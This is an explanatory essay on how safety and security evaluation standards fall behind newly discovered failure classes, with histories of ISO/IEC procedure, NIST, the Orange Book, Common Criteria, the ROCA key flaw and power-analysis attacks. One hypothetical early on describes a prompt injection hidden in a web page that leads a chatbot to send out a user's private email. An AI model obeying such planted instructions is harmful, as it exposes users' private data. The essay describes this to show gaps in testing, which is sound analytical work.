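# How AI safety evaluation standards cope with new kinds of failure

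## What an evaluation standard is and how it falls behind

An evaluation standard is a published document that lists what testers must check a system for, how they must check it and, in some cases, which result counts as a pass. Security chips, encryption software and cars have had such standards for decades, and standards for AI models have begun to appear. A standard can include tests only for dangers its writers have thought of, so a product can meet every requirement and still fail. In 2017, researchers showed that some of Infineon's certified security chips had a flaw, called ROCA, that let an attacker work out secret encryption keys from the matching public ones. The certification tests had not covered that weakness in the way the chips generated keys.

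Most standards start from a list of dangers. Each entry in the list is a threat category, such as "theft of stored keys" or "help with making a chemical weapon", and authors write their tests under these entries. A failure class is a kind of failure with a common cause or form, such as the leakage of a secret through the amount of power a chip draws, and it exists whether or not a standard lists it. Ideally, every failure class would fall under a threat category. If one doesn't, nobody writes a test for it and testers have no particular reason to look for it.

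A certificate is a formal statement that a named version of a product met a particular edition of a standard on a given date. It covers less than buyers tend to assume, because it applies only to that version and the dangers included in that edition, not to any that researchers discover later.

A safety test can stop working for different reasons. Suppose a standard for chatbots has a single test, in which a model must refuse at least 190 of 200 questions about making chemical weapons. After a few years every new model refuses all 200, perhaps because the questions have ended up in training data, and the score no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. The test has become too easy and needs new questions. A different problem arises if a known danger has grown. Models may now know so much that a single answer gives a novice real help, where it once gave only a paragraph from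 a textbook. The test still measures the right thing, but ten failures to refuse are now too many, so it needs a stricter pass mark.

Suppose that chatbots start reading web pages for their users, and somebody hides an instruction in a page that makes the chatbot send out the user's private email. None of the 200 questions tests for this, and neither harder questions nor a stricter pass mark would help. Someone has to notice the failure, persuade others that it is a class of failure rather than a single incident, give it a category, invent a way to measure it, and get the new text through the standard's approval procedure. The subject here is how long this work takes and what shortens it. It is not always clear that a failure is new, and people often dispute first whether an old entry already covers it. A committee could argue, for example, that stolen email is data theft, which it listed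 years ago.

### Two ways to measure the delay

The recognition delay is the time from the first public demonstration of a failure class to its first mention in a given standard. The testing delay is the time from that demonstration to the first required test, with a stated measure or pass mark, for that class.

An invented example shows how the two delays work. A standard for electronic door locks covers forced entry, picking and guessed codes. On 1 March 2020, a researcher publicly shows that a strong magnet held against the casing opens a popular model. On 1 September 2021, a new edition of the standard lists magnets among the dangers manufacturers should consider, but includes no test for them. On 1 June 2023, an amendment requires every lock to stay shut for 60 seconds against a magnet of a stated strength. The recognition delay is 18 months and the testing delay is 39 months. Both start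 on 1 March 2020, so adding them would count the first 18 months twice. For the 21 months between the new edition and the amendment, a lock that a magnet could open could still earn a certificate, even though the standard listed magnets as a danger.

Both delays start at a public demonstration because outsiders can look up that date. Manufacturers or intelligence agencies may have known about the weakness earlier, in which case the real lag is longer. If no test exists yet, the time elapsed is only a lower bound on the testing delay. The recognition delay is easier to shorten, since one vague sentence in a new edition is enough to end it. A short recognition delay combined with a long testing delay therefore deserves some suspicion.

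### How ISO and IEC make and revise a standard

Slow discovery and argument cause some of the lag, but the procedure for writing standards also contributes. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both federations of national standards bodies, write many of the standards used for certification. Under their *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new standard goes through the following stages.

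| Stage | What happens | Time under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must offer experts | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparation | A working group drafts until its experts agree | No fixed length |
| Committee | National members comment on the draft. The committee may repeat this stage or skip it | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
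| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text. A draft that passed enquiry and needs no technical change skips this stage | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

The default ballots and comment period add up to 38 weeks. The rules allow up to 44 more weeks between these stages for preparing and circulating texts, and drafting takes additional time. ISO's project planner offers tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from the approval of the proposal. The two longer tracks differ only in drafting time, since each sets aside about a year between a finished enquiry draft and the published standard. A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. A Standards Norway training chart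 puts the shortest route, which goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry vote, at about nine months. That route suits an existing text that few people dispute, and such a text seldom exists for a new kind of failure.

Two rules in the *Directives* matter more for new dangers than for ordinary updates. The time laboratories spend comparing their results on a proposed test does not count toward the 36-month development limit, so a standard that needs a new measurement can take longer than 36 months. And once the final draft has gone out for its vote, nobody may make technical changes. The secretariat marks any comments "noted for future consideration" and keeps them for the next review, so that edition cannot cover a kind of failure demonstrated during the vote.

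To add a danger to a published standard, the committee needs a revision, or an amendment that reopens only part of the text. Either one repeats the sequence from the working draft onward, without the proposal ballot, although a revision that widens the standard's scope needs a two-thirds vote. A committee may begin at any time, but the rules require only that it review a first edition within five years. It can then confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it wishes. So a failure class that appears just after a first edition could wait five years for the review and roughly three more for the revision. After a confirmation, the wait could reach about fifteen years under the rules. Those are outer limits rather than estimates of the typical wait, but they show that speed depends on a committee choosing to act early.

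The quicker ways to fix a standard don't help either. A correction may remove an error or ambiguity that slipped into the text, but the *Directives* expressly rule out using one to update outdated information. A clarification is even faster, with an answer due four weeks after the responsible group accepts the request, but it may not add or change a requirement.

ISO and IEC have a provisional type of document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A simple majority of a committee's participating members can start one, or the chair can put an outside organisation's existing document directly to the vote. The only compulsory stage is one eight-week ballot, which also requires only a simple majority. Unlike a Technical Report, which must be purely informative, a PAS may contain requirements, so it can include a test with a pass mark. But it has less force than a full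 standard. It must not conflict with an existing standard, competing specifications on the same subject may coexist with it, and within six years the committee must either convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

On paper, a PAS cuts the formal part of the testing delay from a year or more to about two months, but it does not shorten the time experts need to work out how to measure the failure. ISO's help pages describe another fast option, the International Workshop Agreement, which participants write at workshops outside the usual committees. A committee that expects frequent changes can also ask for a standing maintenance agency, or publish the standard as a database with its own update procedure. Such an arrangement seems to suit a growing list of dangers, but someone has to foresee the need for it.

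### How NIST does it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a single government agency that issues its texts without a vote. Its staff write a draft, publish it for comment, revise it and issue the final version, sometimes after a second draft. Its most formal documents are the Federal Information Processing Standards. According to NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, these are for federal agencies' systems outside national security, though other organisations may adopt them. NIST publishes a larger body of guidance as numbered Special Publications. Its *Crypto Publication Review Project* notes that many sectors outside government voluntarily rely on NIST's cryptography documents.

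Comment periods are short. Among the drafts NIST announced in December 2025, a guide to security checklists for IT products was open for comment for a little over five weeks, and one on managing encryption keys for two months. For SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, NIST takes comments on each substantive proposal for 30 to 90 days and can then publish the change in a minor release without waiting for a new edition.

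The time from public draft to final version varies much more. The fifth revision of the checklist guide took five months, from a public draft on 9 December 2025 to the final version that NIST released on 8 May 2026. The document describing how NIST develops cryptographic standards took about 25 months, with a first draft in February 2014, a second in January 2015 and the final version in March 2016. NIST wrote it after public concern about the security of those standards, and the final text commits the agency to a review every five years, or sooner if needed. All these figures exclude the writing that staff do before anything becomes public, so they understate the total time. Comparing them with ISO's 18 to 36 months, which include drafting, therefore makes NIST look faster than it is.

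NIST is also trying to help other bodies draft standards faster. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), one of the consortium's six task groups covers a "zero draft" on AI testing and evaluation. A zero draft is a text that NIST prepares with outside contributors and gives to a standards organisation as a starting point. If it works, it would shorten the drafting stage, which is where ISO's slower tracks take extra months.

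### Who tests the most capable AI models

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The legal definition stayed the same, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms still in use that December. As a result of the order, the NIST unit that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

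Developers do much of the testing of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, largely under policies they write themselves. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which severe dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research also examine models, often before release and on terms agreed with the developer.

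Government institutes also depend mostly on voluntary agreements. NIST describes CAISI's remit as making such agreements with developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its focus is on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. This focus is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it also keeps the centre's attention on dangers that someone has already shown.

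Models with downloadable weights are easier to reach because an evaluator can run them without the developer's permission, but by the time an institute can download a model, everyone else can too. The centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISSI also writes guidance for other evaluators. Its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

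The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models before release. The suggested period is 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is an exception to the voluntary pattern because it requires the developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

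heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the American scheme also includes a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as frontier models. This benchmark is not an evaluation standard. Because it is secret, developers cannot train a model to do well on its questions, but outsiders cannot check what it leaves out or tell when the agency adds a new class of failure.

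## Computer security certificates, from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The National Security Agency was testing commercial products before it had a secret benchmark for AI models. In August 1983 a centre within the agency published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, and began grading operating systems against it for government buyers.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the need for the standard to the armed forces in the late 1960s, when computers began to serve many users at once. The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but it sometimes flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to keep records of both kinds of flight on one mainframe, which people without security clearance would also use. A Defense Department task force concluded that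 no technology of the time could do this safely.

The main threat in the Orange Book was the disclosure of classified data to users without clearance. A text editor with hidden code in it, for example, could copy a secret file into one that anybody can read. Ordinary file permissions would not stop it, because the editor runs with the permissions of the cleared user who opened it. The remedy was mandatory access control, in which the operating system labels every file and user and blocks any program from writing classified data where a less trusted user could read it, whatever the file's owner wants.

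The book sorted products into seven classes. The counts in the table are Lipner's.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed the higher classes | Not counted |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability, an audit trail, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory access control | 28 |
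| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden channels between programs | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamperproof core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 |

The centre expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to the classes it cared about, B2 and above. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or higher, and Digital Equipment, the last major vendor to attempt a high-security system, cancelled its evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market.

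Commercial customers had different worries. A bank, for instance, probably fears a clerk who alters balances more than one who reads them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) objected that the Orange Book gave too little attention to data integrity and contained little about networks, even after the centre issued a supplement on them in 1987. The council also noted that the scheme gave vendors no credit for protections beyond its literal requirements, so a company that foresaw a new danger gained nothing by guarding against it. Mandatory control worked badly on networks even within the armed forces. According to Lipner, a Naval Research Laboratory experiment showed that it made email between people at different clearance levels almost unusable. Designers could exempt some programs from the rules, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical model that justified those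 rules.

### Arguments over what the book meant

Vendors who had helped draft the Orange Book thought they knew how to pass, but some were soon surprised. An early draft had named RACF, IBM's add-on security product, as an example of C2. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this check would slow the system too much, though a competitor had included it and received C2.

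That requirement was plain from the text, but others were not. The book required access controls on "named objects", a phrase that made sense to its authors, but other people had to apply it. In an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000, evaluators and vendors argued about questions such as whether a channel between two running programs counted as a named object, and whether the audit rules applied to operators who could walk up to the machine. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, which the book barely required, and vendors hired contractors to write them.

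Interpretation of this kind can apply an old list to a new danger without a revision, which in principle shortens both the recognition delay and the testing delay. Here it mostly made the result hard to predict. Vendors found the process opaque and one-sided, and the disputes Lipner describes are about access controls and paperwork rather than new forms of attack.

By 1990 so few products had been evaluated that the centre lowered its goals. A 1987 policy had directed agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner lists no more than six evaluations in any year up to 1993, then 17 in 1994, 11 in 1995 and 13 over the next three years combined. These totals count several products more than once. Lipner thinks the slogan worked, though late, because by then a government customer could hardly buy a commercial operating system without a C2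 rating.

The value of the rating is less clear. Microsoft's Windows NT had one, but it applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable media (Schneier 2001, *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*). According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, evaluations could take two or three years, which left rated products one or two generations behind those on sale.

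### Moving the threats into separate documents

Other countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, and vendors had to pay for a second evaluation to sell in Europe. In the late 1990s the governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, now also an ISO/IEC standard. The biggest change was to replace the Orange Book's single threat model with Protection Profiles, separate documents that each cover one type of product, such as firewalls or smartcards. The Common Criteria supply a vocabulary and a method, while each profile names the threats, states the assumptions about the product's surroundings, and shows which requirement counters which threat.

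Profiles should make it easier to cover new kinds of failure, because a group of experts can write one without going through ISO's long procedure for revising the core standard. But nobody is required to write one, and Anderson observes that those who do need not show that it matches the real world, and that some profiles ignored published attacks. One for cash dispensers, written in 1999, missed problems that were already well documented. An industry profile for smartcards dealt largely with keeping the chip's design secret, although most actual attacks probed the chip or measured its power use, which hardly required knowledge of the design. A later German profile for health workers' cards covered both kinds of attack in detail. All three profiles demanded the same assurance level, so a buyer who looked only at the level could not have told them apart.

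The vendor begins an evaluation by writing a Security Target, which specifies the parts of the product under evaluation, the profile it follows, if any, and the security the vendor claims for it. The vendor then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. The laboratory's staff set up the product according to the vendor's instructions, check the documents, run tests and look for vulnerabilities. A national body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews their work and issues the certificate. It also publishes a summary report, but the laboratory's full report stays confidential.

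The Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how thoroughly a product was examined, not how secure it is. EAL1 requires only functional testing, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design. Most vendors choose the lower levels. Of 186 products on a US list in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), 181 were at EAL4 or below. In the same article, Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained that evaluators were testing the paperwork and not the product. He overstated the problem, since every level includes some testing, but documents did take up much of the effort.

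### What the Windows certificate covered

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received EAL4, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the operating-system researcher Shapiro argued that the level meant nothing without knowing which protection profile the product was evaluated against. In his example, a customer needs software that always paints the screen black, but a vendor could earn EAL4 for a program that very reliably paints it red.

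Microsoft had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only accidental or casual attempts to break in. It explicitly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro translated this as advice not to connect the machine to the internet, run email, or install software from anyone the owner did not trust completely. He also claimed that EAL4 did not require anyone to examine the software itself. In Microsoft's defense, he noted that no more complete profile for operating systems existed, and he thought the requirements left commercial Unix-based systems no better off.

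Hostile outsiders were a known danger in 2002, and the profile deliberately excluded them. The threat category was therefore missing by choice, and the recognition delay does not describe the problem. The same thing happens with smaller products. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a network camera whose certificate assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. Profiles for smartcards that make legally binding signatures left out the PC that shows people what they are signing, though a virus on that PC could swap the document.

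Because a certificate covers a fixed configuration, operators must choose between installing a security patch and keeping the certified version, which has a known hole. Schemes let vendors extend a certificate to cover minor changes, but attackers can exploit the hole before the extension is approved. Anderson recounts that the first serious distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many hijacked machines flood a target with traffic, used hospital PCs. Accreditation rules had forced the hospitals to keep an obsolete and unsafe configuration.

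Vendors choose their own laboratory, which adds commercial pressure. Shapiro told Route Fifty that vendors who disliked one evaluator's demands went "down the street" to another. He wanted the evidence behind each certificate made public so that customers could check it.

### ROCA

An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can split the product back into the two primes can work out the private key. With random primes of the usual size nobody knows how to do this. Infineon, however, supplied its chips with a software library that took a shortcut. It built every prime in the form

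p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a fixed product of many small primes and only k and a vary. This leaves far fewer possible primes than the length of the key suggests. As Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, stresses, the fault lay in the construction of the primes and not in the random number generator, so a test of the generator alone would not have found it. The form also leaves a fingerprint. Dividing the public product by M gives a remainder that is again a power of 65537, reduced in the same way, and a short program can check any public key for it.

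An attacker did not need physical access to the chip. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, a cryptography research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, put the worst-case cost of renting computers to attack a key at $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. Affected devices dated back to at least 2012, and some were certified at EAL5 with additional requirements, above the level of most commercial products.

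The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February, and agreed to wait eight months before telling the public. The certified component proved hard to trace through the products built on it. Infineon's chips contained its library, other companies built card platforms on the chips, and the card maker Gemalto supplied Estonia with identity cards. Several of these layers had their own certificates. On 20 June, all EU governments received an incident report from an Austrian health-sector company. It named two affected card products and the firm that had put them together, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues later started from the two products in the Austrian report and followed the cross-references between certificates. They reached more than a hundred other certificates, but not Estonia's.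 Finding it required knowing that the products shared version 1.02.013 of the RSA library.

A Gemalto representative later said he had warned Estonia in June. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Estonian agencies called the information very vague and said they had learned of the flaw from the researchers. They learned of it on 30 August, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards. CRoCS published the flaw on 16 October. At midnight on 3 November, Estonia suspended the certificates on up to 760,000 cards until their owners installed an update, according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017). In September the authorities had found no sign that anyone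 had misused an identity, and nothing in the later accounts suggests that anyone did.

The Security Target stated that the chip generated keys by a standard algorithm, but Infineon had devised its own method, which no outside cryptographer had analysed. The German laboratory TÜViT approved it. Petr Svenda, one of the discoverers of the flaw, blames the evaluators' failure to catch it on the conditions under which laboratories work. *Breaking the Estonian ID* (Svenda 2025) notes that laboratories can see a product's internal design, but have too little time and may lose the vendor as a customer if their analysis is tough. Outside researchers often cannot see the design, but they have plenty of time. Svenda's group found ROCA without taking a chip apart, by collecting a large number of keys from many smartcards for an earlier study and looking at the statistics.

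It is debatable whether ROCA was a new class of failure. In 2013 other researchers had broken keys from Taiwanese citizen cards whose random number generator was faulty, so predictable keys were a known danger. ROCA was a new form of that danger because the generator worked but the primes were structured. An evaluator who had tested the finished keys, instead of only the parts that produced them, might have caught both flaws.

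BSI responded by planning to have its reports state when a product's in-house cryptography departs from a recommended standard. This would give buyers useful information, but it would not test the cryptography. Neither BSI nor ANSSI had withdrawn the affected certificates by 2021. BSI held that it could withdraw a certificate only if the evidence behind it had been wrong, and that buyers should expect any certificate to lose value as attacks improve. By contrast, Anderson notes that insurance laboratories in Germany have cancelled their approvals of locks as lock-picking tools got better.

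### Counting flaws in certified products

ROCA is a single case, so it does not show how often certified products fail. Lipner writes that when independent researchers began to hunt for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, it became evident that evaluated products "fared no better under attack" than others. He was in a good position to judge, having reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later run Microsoft's programme for writing secure software, but he gives no figures.

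Janovsky, Svenda and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and linked them to the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the vendor, name and version of each product affected by a published flaw. Their program matched a certified product to a listed one if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

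The program found at least one published vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). Of the vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were public beforehand, though vendors may have patched some of them before the evaluation without changing the version number the program relied on. But one vendor did not fix three flaws until three years after certification, although they had been public before its product was first certified.

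The true share is almost certainly higher. Many flaws never get a database entry, and many certified products do not appear in the database under a recognisable name, so the program could link only 13% of certificates to any product in it. Smartcard makers rarely report to the database. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, ROCA and an attack on a chip in Google's Titan security key, and they left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. The program linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Two errors made the measured share too high, but they seem small next to the omissions. About one match in nine was wrong, and the program counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the vendor had kept out of the evaluation.

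Higher assurance levels had no detectable relation to the number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer), but they were associated with less severe ones (−0.28). Six of nine individual requirements, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35. The researchers call this relationship strong, which overstates it, and the severity comparison can include only products with a known vulnerability. Companies that pay for a higher level may also be more careful or sell simpler products. Still, this is the best quantitative evidence that the extra scrutiny helps.

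The most common of the 3,114 vulnerabilities were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by failures to check input and leaks of sensitive information. Much the same flaws are common in open-source software. Programmers had known about them for decades, so most of these products failed in ways that the standards' writers could have imagined. Evaluators missed particular bugs of familiar types, and a new threat category would not have helped them find those. The 59% therefore does not measure how far the standard lags behind new dangers.

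### Narrower tests after 2014

Some of the national bodies that ran the schemes also began to question the process as early as 2005, according to Lipner, and the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, with all their design documents, brought no benefit. In March 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on it would run only tightly specified tests of particular features.

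The US scheme has also dropped assurance levels. Every product of a given type must now meet the same profile exactly, with published tests for each requirement. This makes results comparable and leaves vendors much less room to choose an easy target. But it also ties the evaluation more closely to the profile's requirements, so it matters more how quickly experts update them.

Certification can reasonably be defended for raising the baseline of security. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required, such as individual access controls and audit logs, are now common. Lipner accepts this but is unsure whether vendors would have added those features anyway. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good because it led researchers and vendors to pursue approaches that failed. Even Shapiro told Route Fifty that evaluation was no worse than other inspection processes, though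 not worth its cost. Anderson is scathing about the laboratories but finds the Common Criteria useful as a long checklist that keeps engineers from forgetting known threats.

A former evaluator has since described the process from the inside. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, sorts what goes wrong in Common Criteria evaluations into nine kinds:

- The vendor draws the boundary of the evaluation badly.
- The product cannot meet the profile its vendor has chosen.
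- Claimed features do not work as described.
- The written evidence is poor.
- The cryptography comes from suppliers, and the vendor cannot document it.
- Testing is thin where a function is hard to reach.
- The search for vulnerabilities is shallow.
- The setup guide does not lead to the certified configuration.
- The product or its settings change after certification.

Patel traces seven of these to decisions that a product team could make differently. The other two, the shallow search for vulnerabilities and the changes after certification, come from the design of the scheme. In evaluations against a US-style profile, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws, then tries to exploit what it finds as an attacker with basic skills would. The method has no step for finding unknown flaws, and how far an evaluator goes beyond the minimum depends on skill, curiosity and the time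 left. ROCA suggests that the stricter evaluations have the same weakness, since the affected chips had passed an analysis meant to show that they could withstand highly capable attackers.

The taxonomy does not estimate how often each problem occurs. Patel based it on public documents and his work at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he says he has the least first-hand knowledge of vulnerability analysis. He lists products with machine-learning components among the open problems. Evaluators usually test a list of claims one at a time, but a trained model's behaviour does not come as a list, and each retraining produces a new version. Patel does not think anyone yet knows what security requirements such a component should meet, or how a laboratory would test them.

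## Cryptographic modules and attacks that read power and timing

Vendors choose much of what a Common Criteria evaluation covers. They have less choice under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, because it sets the same requirements for everyone. These modules are the chips, circuit boards or software libraries that hold a product's keys and do its encrypting. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive but unclassified information. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that an accredited laboratory tests the module, then the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run together, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

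The standard sets requirements in 11 areas, including authentication, self-tests and physical security, and defines four levels. A Level 1 module needs an approved algorithm and ordinary production-grade parts. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the module. At Level 3, the module may have to erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect intrusion from any direction, so that an agency can leave it in an unguarded place.

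### A correct algorithm that leaks its key

In August 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed at the CRYPTO conference that an attacker could work out a secret key by timing the device that used it. Many devices ran RSA by going through the secret exponent one bit at a time. They squared the running result for every bit after the first, then multiplied if the bit was 1. For the exponent 13, or 1101 in binary, the steps are square, multiply, square, square, multiply. If a squaring takes 10 microseconds and a multiplication 12, the whole calculation takes 54. The three squarings take 30, which leaves 24 for two multiplications, so two of the last three bits are ones. Kocher's attack also finds their positions, because a multiplication takes slightly longer for some messages than for others. An attacker who times many messages can guess one bit at a time and keep the guess that better predicts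 the times.

Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun then developed a similar attack that uses power consumption, called differential power analysis. They announced it in 1998 and published the paper in August 1999. A toy chip with a two-bit key shows how it works. The chip flips each bit of a two-bit input wherever the key has a 1, then computes a result that is 1 only if both new bits are 1. It draws 50 units of power when the result is 0 and 54 when it is 1. The secret key is 10, which turns the input 01 into 11, so only that input draws 54 units. The attacker, who knows the inputs and the design, tries all four possible keys to see which one matches the power measurements.

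| Guessed key | Input that should give a 1 | Power for that input | Average for the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 50 | 51.3 | −1.3 |
| 01 | 10 | 50 | 51.3 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 01 | 54 | 50 | +4 |
| 11 | 00 | 50 | 51.3 | −1.3 |

Only the correct guess produces a clear positive difference. On a real chip, noise from other activity would hide this four-unit signal in a single measurement, but the attacker can average many measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 units, the average of 10,000 measurements is off by only about 0.2 units. Long keys add little protection because the attacker can recover them in pieces. A 128-bit key has too many possible values to try them all, but testing 256 values for each of its 16 bytes separately takes only 4,096 guesses.

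The algorithm in both examples works correctly. A laboratory working to FIPS 140-1, the 1994 edition, would have checked that a module encrypted properly and that nobody could open it unnoticed. A chip that leaked information through its timing or power use could pass both checks, because seals and coatings don't prevent anyone from measuring either. Intelligence agencies had worried for decades about stray signals from cipher machines, but the public standard had no requirement that covered this kind of attack. Kocher's work made it cheap enough to matter for commercial products. Such attacks are now called side-channel attacks, or non-invasive attacks in the standards.

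### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

NIST issued FIPS 140-2 on 25 May 2001. The new edition described timing and power analysis in a section on "other attacks" but did not require vendors to protect against them, as Route Fifty's *New crypto standard to require protection against power analysis* noted in December 2009. NIST began to review the standard in January 2005 and hoped to approve a successor by May 2006.

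The first draft, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, came out on 13 July 2007 and proposed five levels and a separate area for non-invasive attacks. Modules would need protection against timing attacks at Level 3, power analysis at Level 4 and attacks using electromagnetic emissions at Level 5. Vendors would have to document each defence, but the non-invasive section specified no measurement or pass mark. Adopting the draft would have created a requirement without ending the testing delay.

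NIST released a second draft, *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3*, on 11 December 2009. It went back to four levels and kept the requirement to mitigate non-invasive attacks at the higher levels. NIST asked for more comments on 30 August 2012 and later retired the draft without further action.

The drafts did have some effect. Jun told Route Fifty that government and contractors had given the subject much more attention over the previous six months, and vendors of programmable chips were planning defences to meet the expected rules. Smartcard makers had moved earlier. An estimated 4 billion devices with protection against power analysis were due to ship in 2009, most of them smartcard chips. Jun and Kocher had a financial interest, since their company held patents on the countermeasures and licensed them to chip makers. Still, a large part of the market appears to have adopted protection without waiting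 for FIPS 140. Route Fifty reported that protecting a device was fairly straightforward, but that it was hard to specify how much protection was enough.

According to the Federal Register (2019), there was no consensus on a new edition until ISO and IEC revised their module standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in 2012. That standard had grown out of earlier versions of FIPS 140. In August 2015 NIST asked whether it should adopt the international text. Of the seventeen organisations and individuals that replied, eleven favoured a revised standard, five were neutral and one was opposed. Most respondents worried that they would have to pay for a document that had been free.

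The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. It took effect on 22 September 2019, and testing began a year later. The standard contains few requirements of its own. It takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, and NIST may replace the annexes with its own Special Publications. *Geomys Go FIPS 140-3*, a newsletter for programmers, calls it "basically an empty pointer" and says NIST swaps the annexes because changing an ISO or FIPS standard is "too painful".

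### No approved side-channel test at any level

The ISO text requires modules at Levels 3 and 4 to pass tests against approved metrics for non-invasive attacks. Many descriptions of FIPS 140-3 treat this as the American rule too. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, for example, lists testing of defences against these attacks at higher levels among the new requirements.

NIST replaced the annex that should contain the metrics. It published the replacement, SP 800-140F, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), in draft on 9 October 2019 and in final form on 20 March 2020. Despite its title, the document approved no metrics. Under entry 12.A of NIST's implementation guidance, laboratories treat defences against side channels as "mitigation of other attacks" until SP 800-140F defines requirements. This is much the same status the defences had in 2001, and it leaves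 vendors free to claim no such defence.

NIST published a draft revision, Schaffer's second version (2021), on 20 August 2021 and took comments for a month. NIST was still developing the text in January 2025, and a NIST page updated in January 2026 still listed it as a draft. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which records every change to the implementation guidance up to 20 November 2026, lists no change since mid-2023 to entry 12.A or on non-invasive attacks. So US validation does not currently require a side-channel test with an approved metric at any of the four levels.

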